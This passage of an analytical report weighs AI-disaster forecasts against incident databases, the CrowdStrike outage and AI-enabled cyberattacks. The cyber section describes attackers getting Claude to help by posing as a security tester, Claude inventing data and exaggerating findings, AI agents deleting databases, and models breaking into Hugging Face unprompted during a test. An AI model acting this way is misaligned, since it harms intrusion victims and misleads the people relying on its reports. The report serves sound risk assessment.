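A constant rate is hard to defend for a technology that is changing so quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without human help doubles about every four months. Forecasters who expect more capable systems to be more dangerous should put most of their 80% in the later years.

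*Decay Functions* gives the example of a 30% forecast for a two-year period. If the risk is spread evenly, six months without an event should lower the forecast to about 24%. If all the risk falls in the final month, the forecast should stay at 30%.

The table applies the same idea to the 80% and 10% forecasts. Each row assumes that both forecasters expect the risk to grow at the same rate.

| Yearly rate of events | Chance of no event by December 2026, from the 80% forecast | The same, from the 10% forecast | Likelihood ratio for the sceptic | What the 80% forecast should now be |
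|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 65% | 97% | 1.5 | 69% |
| Rises by half each year | 89% | 99% | 1.1 | 78% |
| Doubles each year | 97% | 99.8% | 1.03 | 79% |

If the rate doubles each year, nearly two years without a disaster barely distinguish an 80% forecast from a 10% one. Pessimists could therefore use a rising rate as an excuse, so it should count in their favor only if they described the rise in advance. The Manifold traders who bet on each year separately did forecast in advance how the rate would change. Their October 2025 prices imply an 18% chance of a disaster in 2026, then 27%, 16%, 17% and 24% in the following years, each assuming no earlier disaster. These chances are much closer to a constant rate than to a doubling one. The traders used a different attribution rule from the Metaculus forecasters, but their prices suggest that the constant-rate calculation is not unfair to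 pessimists.

Trout and colleagues describe an index of AI incidents that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Use of AI grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The researchers warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Most of the incidents are also small, so a doubling in their number does not necessarily mean that the chance of a disaster has doubled.

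### Why averages fail for rare, large losses

The Brier score and the likelihood ratio depend on whether an event happened, not on how large it was. Size matters a great deal when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. Suppose AI accidents cost $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other year. The long-run average is about $1 billion a year, but over any four years there is a 96% chance that the observed average is only $10 million.

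Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, show how badly ordinary sampling can fail. In one heavy-tailed distribution they describe, 85% of observations are below the average. In a more extreme one, where a fifth of cases account for about four-fifths of the total, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 do for a normal distribution. They consider the Brier score suitable for scoring forecasts of whether a loss will pass a threshold, but not forecasts of how large it will be, and they regard forecasting tournaments as a poor guide to managing heavy-tailed risks.

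Trout and colleagues see signs that AI losses may have a heavy tail, though this is still uncertain. The worst single losses have grown even as incidents per unit of use have fallen. Their example from 2022 is an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results had led to the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If the tail is heavy, a falling incident rate is not very reassuring, because one very large loss could outweigh all the others.

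The record of widely used chatbots covers four years. A longer record would help less in estimating the chance of a rare disaster than in estimating the chance of a common accident. Scientists have records of the Sun from well before the great solar storm of 1859, yet the methods Samotsvety considered for estimating the chance of another such storm gave answers from 0.7% to about 11% per decade.

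### How both sides can claim success

None of these calculations works unless people agree on whether the event has happened. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) came from a forecasting group associated with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Three forecasters gave it a 19% chance. If criminals used a chatbot to write part of a program that locked the computers of 200 companies, a pessimist could claim a correct forecast by calling 200 companies "large-scale" and the chatbot's code an "important causal role". A sceptic could also claim to be right, because criminals had carried out larger attacks without AI and would have managed this one too.

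Precise wording can also fail by replacing the question people care about with a different one. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question's resolution criteria relied on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts the 96% but argues that the definition is too weak to matter for policy.

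Pessimists can also say that their warnings prevented the disaster. Taleb and colleagues point out that a forecast that changes people's behaviour can no longer be judged by what happens afterwards. In their view, the US health official Anthony Fauci was describing what would happen if nobody acted when he warned in 2020 that coronavirus infections could reach 100,000 a day. A similar case in AI is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and at first restricted access so that defenders could repair the flaws. If that prevented a billion-dollar attack, the lack of one is no evidence against the people who feared it. But they would need to show which flaws attackers would otherwise have used, since pessimists could make the same claim after any year without a disaster.

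## What incident databases count and what they miss

The EU and California require companies to report some serious AI incidents to the authorities. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has to make those reports public. People checking whether a predicted disaster has happened therefore rely mostly on databases that volunteers and software compile from the news.

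### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Human editors decide which submissions become entries. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for the AI, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence.

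Editors judge the AI's role by a version of the contribution rule, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They also record allegations without ruling on whether they are true, so an entry is only a reason to investigate an event.

The database's threshold for harm is low. A court filing that a lawyer had to correct can qualify, as can an unjustified account suspension. An outage that only annoys people does not, even if thousands complain. Near misses count when something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting power to a robot that was behaving dangerously. They usually don't count if the robot detected the problem and shut itself down.

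Editors add later articles, lawsuits and official findings about an event to its existing entry. But they can give a fraud or propaganda campaign its own entry and also create separate entries for episodes within it, so some harm appears twice.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm), and unrelated news. Another model uses three of the articles about an event to summarize it and rate its severity.

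To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries most similar to a new one and uses a model to check whether any of them belongs with it. But it adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. Coverage of a death and of the trial two years later could therefore appear as two incidents.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses entries from the AI Incident Database instead of collecting its own. A language model labels each incident by severity, cause and type of risk, and gives a short reason for each label, which helps people trace mistakes. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* acknowledges that the tool still misclassifies some incidents.

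### The yearly totals

Until 2022, the AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year. The total for 2023 was 149, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), which took the figure from Stanford University's yearly AI Index. *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a chapter of that index, gives 233 for 2024, up 56%. *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives 362 for 2025, up another 55%. These totals can still change because editors keep adding older events.

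There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries from May to July. The three previous roundups listed 101 for August to October 2025, 108 for November to January and 109 for February to April, bringing the twelve-month total to 466.

At least 47 of the latest 148 entries describe events from before 2026, including an arrest in 2021. At least 15 come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. As Atherton warns, such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching, so they do not measure how often harm occurs.

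The OECD monitor has about ten times as many incidents. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since, so some of the change around that date may come from the new method. Incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news (OECD, 2025), which means other AI coverage has grown even faster.

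### More use, more reporting or more harm per use

A rising count can have three causes, which multiply together:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If use tripled and the share recorded doubled, the count would triple even if each use became half as harmful.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three for conversations in which people in the US talked to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a response as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

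| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
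| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

The estimates suggest that total harm from chatbots rose much less than the six- to tenfold increase a reader would infer from the database entries alone, and that each conversation became safer. The key figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing improvement, and the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. When they allowed for errors in the estimates, they estimated a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, and a 10% chance that harm per conversation had risen. The remaining cases were too close to call.

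In Trout and colleagues' index, incidents also grew more slowly than use. The evidence from a McKinsey survey in Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter is more mixed. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents, but the share of those organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. More use and more reporting could explain most of the rise in the databases without any increase in harm per use.

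That conclusion does not extend to deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether cyberattacks or deepfake scams had become more harmful per attempt, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

### Whether incidents are becoming more severe

The MIT tracker's severity labels might show whether incidents are getting worse as well as more numerous. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents and independently rated each for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The measure counts a three-step gap between ratings nine times as much as a one-step gap.

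The reviewers then discussed their ratings and agreed on a joint answer. Several language models matched that answer at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. MIT considers this a sign that automated labelling can work, but the reviewers' agreement of 0.31 is a low standard, and ten incidents are too few for a precise result.

Averaging over hundreds of incidents would reduce the effect of random labeling mistakes, but not of consistent ones. If reporters started to describe injuries in more detail, or the tracker moved to a stricter model, the average severity rating could rise with no change in the harm itself. MIT plans to relabel the whole database with a newer model, which would at least mean that the same model rated every year. MIT also warns that language models tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow part of the scale, which could hide the few extreme events that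 matter most here. A small change in average severity is therefore weak evidence that harm has changed. For a threshold of 100 deaths, counting deaths directly is better than relying on the labels.

### Too few entries or too many

One reason to think incident databases undercount harms is that a harm must pass through six steps, described by Mengesha and colleagues, to appear in one. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass the record on. A database must then pick up the report, and the harm must fit its definition. If half of the remaining harms got through each step, only one in 64 would appear. Dramatic events with English-speaking victims are the most likely to get through. A credit-scoring system that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes may never appear.

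Williams and Scurrell call the yearly totals "severe underestimates", because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reporting only for very serious harm. Companies can also miss their own failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

The case that databases overcount is strongest for the OECD monitor, where 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm concerned only three individual cases. The monitor's total of about 17,000 entries in September 2026 also includes hazards, and the newest entry that month described a company's simulation in which AI agents developed their own shorthand. Hazards made up more than a third of the entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. The monitor's software also labelled an account of job losses as an incident, with a note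 that the information was "unverified and anonymous".

Both criticisms are right, because databases can list a famous case several times and miss thousands of private ones. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. Missing events are a smaller problem for the disasters in the forecasts. An accident that killed 100 people would make the news almost anywhere, though the coverage might not mention AI's part in it, especially if criminals or an army had used the AI and wanted to keep that secret.

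### A forecast of 6 to 11 times as many incidents

A team at a forecasting hackathon predicted that the AI Incident Database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. They fitted the database's data with a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in which the expected total grows by a fixed percentage each year. They allowed for faster growth from about 2021, gave recent years more weight and scaled up the count for the incomplete latest year. They ran many randomised versions of the model to get a range.

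Extending the recent trend gives a similar result. A sixfold rise over five years means growth of 43% a year, and an elevenfold rise means 62%. Growth of 55% a year, the 2025 rate, would give a ninefold rise. When the team tested the model on 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data, it did not always beat a simple average of recent years, though it did much better in 2024, when the count jumped.

In the model, growth never levels off and incidents are independent of one another, which the Kosovo entries are not. The team also noted that one person had compiled half of the reports. The forecast implies a rise from 362 incidents in 2025 to about 2,200 to 4,000 a year, or at least 540 every three months. The editors added 148 in their busiest recent quarter. The forecast's accuracy will depend partly on how many editors the database has and how much of their work they automate.

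### Why a count cannot test a forecast of one disaster

The database counts each incident once, regardless of how many people it harmed. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, and an AI malfunction that killed 100 people would have raised that total by only one. A deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, which may have involved AI targeting, has one entry, as does a delivery robot's crash into a Chicago bus shelter a month later.

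A rising count could still be indirect evidence of disaster risk if small incidents and disasters had the same causes, but most entries don't share causes with disasters. Of the 148 in Atherton's latest roundup, 71 concern scams and impersonation, political manipulation, or errors in court filings and other formal records, which are a poor guide to whether an AI agent could shut down a power grid. Another 29 involve robots, vehicles and other physical systems, or AI agents and cyberattacks, and a steady rise in those would be more worrying.

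Reports of near misses in critical systems would be even more useful. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect them, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The AI Incident Database includes some near misses, but its editors normally leave out failures that developers caught in testing or that a built-in safeguard stopped.

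## What ordinary software failures cost: the CrowdStrike outage as a yardstick

Knowing how often digital systems cause billion-dollar losses without AI helps in judging forecasts of an AI failure that large. The best-documented case is the outage of July 19, 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and at least one emergency phone line, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

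### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called Falcon, which watches for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out detection rules, which describe suspicious behaviour to look for. The faulty file contained detection rules, which the company did not release in stages.

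CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon added detection of attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition for the new detection rules listed 21 values to check, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.

Nobody noticed the missing value for nearly five months, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked the value up. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there.

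On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position. The software that checked rules before release approved it because that software was also designed for 21 values. On customers' computers, Falcon then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. In most programs, such an error would close only that program, but part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer.

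CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again before they could download a correction. GeekWire reported that staff had to start them in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the file. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, someone had to do this by hand on each computer unless the company could automate the repair. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online.

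The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft explained in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the outage had broad effects because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

The outage does not count as an AI harm under any of the three attribution rules. Falcon contains AI models, but CrowdStrike described the faulty rules as "separate and distinct" from them. A headline saying that an AI security product had crashed millions of computers would have been accurate but misleading, and software that identifies AI incidents in news stories could easily include the outage by mistake.

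### What the outage cost

The best-known estimate of the damage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix monitors online services and sells insurance against outages. Its estimate covers direct losses at the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. About 125 of them lost money, an average of $44 million each. Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.9 billion in total. The six airlines lost about $860 million, an average of $143 million each, while manufacturers lost an average of $6 million.

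Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) based these figures on a financial model, data on past outages and live monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses. The estimate excludes smaller companies and knock-on effects, so the worldwide total was probably higher. But Parametrix published it only five days after the outage and did not calculate it by adding up companies' reported losses.

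Insurers expected to pay much less. Parametrix assumed they would cover 10% to 20% of the loss, as in past cases, which gives $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion worldwide. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024). Many policies don't cover losses from the first 4 to 12 hours of an outage. Coverage was also narrower because the outage wasn't a cyberattack, as Fortune (2024) reported. A forecast question based on insured losses could therefore have resolved No for an outage that cost more than $5 billion.

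### The dispute over Delta's losses

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and claimed more than $500 million in losses, according to ASIS International. That is more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all six airlines. Delta took much longer to recover than the other five, so Delta and CrowdStrike disagree about how much of the loss CrowdStrike caused.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's outdated computer systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, replied that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice. Fortune (2024) reported CrowdStrike's claim that its chief executive had contacted Bastian personally and got no response. Delta also accused CrowdStrike of releasing the update without proper testing or a staged rollout. CrowdStrike's own review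 concluded that detection rules should go out in stages, which supports part of Delta's accusation.

In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence by CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge cited Delta's claim that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, ITPro reported in *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. The ruling allowed the case to continue without establishing that this claim was true. The judge also dismissed Delta's most serious allegations, including fraud, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

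Passengers also sued CrowdStrike, but a federal court dismissed their case because federal law bars state-law claims about airline services, according to CrowdStrike (2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal on appeal. In January 2026, another judge let passengers pursue some claims against Delta, according to Caulder (2026).

None of these rulings divided the blame between the two companies. The outage would pass a $1 billion threshold even without Delta's losses, so the division doesn't matter here. But if an AI had caused a smaller outage, the answer to a forecast question could depend on who was responsible for a slow recovery.

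### Other failures, and a yearly rate

Like the CrowdStrike outage, the NotPetya attack of 2017 began with a software update. Russian military hackers hid a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to break into Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical payments. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put the cost that year at about $3 billion.

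The US flight stoppage of November 13, 2026 is a more doubtful case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours after its communications network failed. A contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper wires with fibre-optic cables at a remote site in Arkansas when a router flooded the network with connection attempts, according to Claims Journal's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost 'Billions of Dollars,' Duffy Says* (2026). The fault spread to 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes between airports. L3Harris later blamed two incompatible types of router (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The head of the FAA had already said there was "zero evidence of anything AI related" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Delta CEO Ed Bastian believes 'human error' and faulty equipment led to*).

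Whether this stoppage cost $1 billion depends on the estimate used. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it had cost the economy "billions of dollars", but he was also asking for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (Vasile, 2026) reports the investment firm Bernstein's estimate that the four largest US airlines lost at least $345 million. If they lost $345 million, the total would reach $1 billion only if everyone else lost $655 million. It is possible but far from certain that other losses were that high, since they would equal about $440 for each of the 1.5 million affected passengers counted in The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

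If the flight stoppage counts, three such failures have occurred since the start of 2024, or about one a year. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 3 a year. The list is incomplete and leaves out the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which attackers hijacked an AI tool.

As a rough check, CyberCube's model estimates that insurers should expect a loss as large as CrowdStrike's once every two to six years. If insurers cover 10% to 20% of the damage, a $1 billion failure would cost them only $100 million to $200 million, well below CyberCube's estimate for CrowdStrike. Smaller losses happen more often, so the model implies a billion-dollar failure at least every two years or so. One a year is a reasonable but very uncertain round number.

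### What the rate means for forecasts

Ordinary digital failures already cross a $1 billion threshold, so AI could reach it just by causing some of the failures that people and other software cause now. Suppose, as an illustration, that one billion-dollar failure happens each year and AI is mainly at fault in a fifth of them. The expected number of AI failures in five years is then 1 × 0.2 × 5 = 1. If they happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of none is e^(−1), or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

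The table gives the same five-year probability under other assumptions.

| Billion-dollar failures per year | AI at fault in 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 22% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 | 22% | 39% | 63% | 92% |
| 2 | 39% | 63% | 86% | 99% |

AI was not mainly at fault in any of the three recent failures, but that is weak evidence that it is mainly at fault in only a small share of failures. If the true share were a fifth, there would still be a 51% chance of seeing no such case among three failures.

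The 80% forecast on Metaculus implies about 0.23 qualifying events a year. The question counts only malfunctions, which excludes attacks like the one on Change Healthcare and leaves two accidents in about three years. At that rate, AI would have to cause a third of such accidents to justify the forecast, or two-thirds if the flight stoppage cost less than $1 billion and so doesn't qualify. Those shares are large, but the forecast could come true through the kinds of accidents that already happen.

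The forecast could come true even if software became more reliable. An AI reviewer might well have detected that CrowdStrike's definition listed 21 values and its code supplied 20. Suppose better checking halved the number of billion-dollar failures to one every two years, but AI caused half of those that remained. The chance of AI causing at least one within five years would still be 71%.

A threshold of $100 billion, like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, largely avoids this problem. The estimated loss from the CrowdStrike outage is about a twentieth of that. In CyberCube's model, an event expected once in 200 years can cost insurers 234% of their yearly premiums, or about $35 billion. If insurers covered 20% of the total damage, the total would be $175 billion. Ordinary failures that large should therefore be very rare.

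### When AI writes the faulty code

Nothing in CrowdStrike's account suggests that ChatGPT wrote the bug, a possibility one trader on Manifold had raised. The person who wrote the billion-dollar question compared AI coding tools to "smart autocomplete" and was reluctant to blame AI for code that a human had approved.

That comparison works best when a programmer accepts a few suggested words at a time, and is less convincing when an agent writes a thousand lines and a person approves them after a quick look. The same author would still blame the AI if people had skipped required checks, so a disaster would count if nobody reviewed the code, and probably wouldn't if someone reviewed it carefully. A hasty review falls between the two, and investigators may be unable to tell how carefully someone read the code.

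It can also be hard to name one main cause of an outage. In its review, CrowdStrike listed six faults, including the missing 21st value, tests that were too narrow, an error in the checking software and the lack of a staged rollout. If an AI had written the definition with 21 values and people had been responsible for everything else, the AI would probably not be to blame under the primary-cause rule, because people had several chances to catch its mistake or limit the damage. The outage could count under the malfunction rule because the AI made an error nobody intended, although Metaculus would exclude it if people had failed to monitor the AI properly.

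The contribution rule seems simpler because the computers would not have crashed without the AI's mistake, though programmers also miscount values without AI, and one might have made the same mistake. Researchers can't tell from a single outage whether AI made the error more likely. They would need to compare how often people and AI make serious mistakes in similar code.

The choice of rule could affect AI's share of the blame more than the number of failures does. If blame always passes to the human who approved the code, AI's share under the primary-cause rule could stay close to zero even if AI wrote nearly all software. Under the contribution rule, its share could rise roughly in line with the amount of code it writes.

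### Whether outages are a fair comparison

A sceptic could object that the rate of ordinary outages is no guide to the risk from AI, because a bad update has little in common with the AI failures people fear. CrowdStrike's file had no goal and did not adapt, and it stopped spreading once the company withdrew it. An AI agent might try other approaches if its first one failed, or interfere with attempts to stop it.

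The objection is sound for forecasts of mass deaths or a takeover, but much weaker for a threshold of $1 billion in damage, because an AI can cause that much without pursuing a goal of its own. The AI errors in critical infrastructure that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected could resemble the CrowdStrike bug. A fault in an AI model can also spread the same way, because a company that updates a popular model without a staged rollout changes it for many customers at once.

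Some AI failures could be harder to repair than the CrowdStrike outage. AI agents have deleted databases, and restarting a computer does not bring back lost data. The CrowdStrike fault was also obvious, because computers crashed as soon as they loaded the bad file. If an AI slowly introduced errors into medical or financial records, nobody might notice for months, and by then the backups could contain the same errors.

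## Cyber intrusions carried out with AI

Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, cyberattacks are deliberate, so they usually fail the malfunction rule, but researchers have warned for years that AI would make them cheaper and more common. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early warning. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its 26 authors. In 2025 Amodei's company, Anthropic, disclosed that spies had used its AI for attacks much like those the paper described.

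### What forecasters expected

Brundage and colleagues noted that criminals have to choose between sending one crude email to a million people, few of whom will fall for it, and researching one person to write a convincing message, which takes skilled labour. If AI did the research and the writing, attackers could send convincing messages to many people. More people could carry out attacks, even without speaking the victim's language. The researchers also expected attacks to become harder to trace, and attackers to exploit weaknesses in the AI systems their victims used.

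"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, which takes its forecast to early 2023. It gave no probabilities and warned that its scenarios were not "definitive forecasts". In one scenario, criminals use AI to find software flaws, which a program called WannaLaugh exploits to infect hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people then pay €300 each to recover their data, for a total of at least €3 billion.

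The 2017 NotPetya attack had already reached that scale without AI. WannaCry, another program that spread that year, caused about $1 billion in damage, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*.

Forecasting platforms later collected probability estimates of the risk. Two Metaculus questions covered attacks that made important use of a large language model (LLM), with deadlines in September and December 2024. The later question required only one death, $10 million in damage, or a hospital, government facility or sizeable company left unable to carry on its basic work, according to the criteria copied in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. A third Metaculus question, on an infrastructure disaster in a G20 country (one of the world's large economies), had a financial threshold 100 times higher. All three resolved No.

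The $3 billion break-in at Change Healthcare happened before all three deadlines, but its size did not decide these questions, because nobody showed that a language model had mattered.

The three Metaculus forecasters who answered the question from Gary Marcus's group gave a 19% chance that AI would play an important part in a "large-scale" attack in 2025.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) has the most detailed criteria. To count, an attack had to make substantial use of AI, disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 1, 2026, and come from a group that a government or major security company linked to a state. A two-hour outage or a $1 million loss counted as disruption, but spying that interrupted nothing did not. The question's background notes cited a survey in which half of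 respondents at infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. Even so, the question resolved No, and on the final day the 67 forecasters gave Yes a 4% chance.

On a Metaculus question that is still open, forecasters gave an 11% chance that an attack on AI systems would cause a significant power blackout in the United States before 2028.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

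In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

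Human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to attacking them, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Claude did most of the work between these decisions, including searching networks for weaknesses and sorting stolen data by intelligence value. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and an operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a stolen database and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

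Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. In a case Anthropic had found only a few months earlier, people had still directed the attack closely.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

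The campaign does not count under the malfunction rule, because Claude was doing what its users told it to do, and its malfunctions made the attack less effective. The contribution rule clearly covers the campaign if Anthropic's estimate is even roughly right.

The primary-cause rule is harder to apply. The people who spent ten minutes approving an attack decided that it would happen, so an AI that did 90% of the tactical work is not thereby responsible for 90% of the harm. State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident* divides responsibility among the state that gave the orders, the operators who deceived the model and the company that ran it. Under Carlini's wording, the people would be to blame. Attacks that a person merely ordered could count under Manifold's billion-dollar question, but these operators did more than that.

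These intrusions don't count toward a forecast with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, because Anthropic reported no deaths and did not estimate the value of the stolen information.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders cannot check much of the story because Anthropic named no victims and its report contains no technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the report recommends that security teams use AI for defence and Anthropic sells an AI that can do this.

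The estimate of 80% to 90% is particularly hard to assess because Anthropic did not explain how it counted units of work. It pointed to the operation's speed, which peaked at several actions a second. No person could have typed each command that fast, but ordinary hacking programs are fast too, and the attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available ones. Better evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, as would be expected if it was reading stolen files but not if it was explaining techniques to a human hacker.

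Other doubts concern the campaign's importance. BISI, a British security think tank, called the operations modest in scope and noted that few succeeded. The reliance on standard tools could also suggest that little about the attacks was new. But Anthropic argued that if attackers need only common tools and an AI to coordinate them, groups with less money and skill can copy the method. The State of AI Report accepted that Claude's errors had limited the damage, but said the cost of a sophisticated attack was falling towards the price of running the model.

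Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a test, using at least three previously unknown security flaws. The break-in makes it easy to believe that an AI was able to do most of the work in the 2025 attack, but it does not confirm Anthropic's percentage.

### More cases in 2026

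Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind the cyberattacks included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money and individuals with political motives. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (Constantin, 2026) links cases in the report to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

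According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic thought that elaborate attacks no longer required sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals could pose threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. That is close to what Brundage and colleagues had predicted. Anthropic was more concerned that attackers could work faster at every stage of an attack, and against more targets with fewer people, than that AI could find new security flaws.

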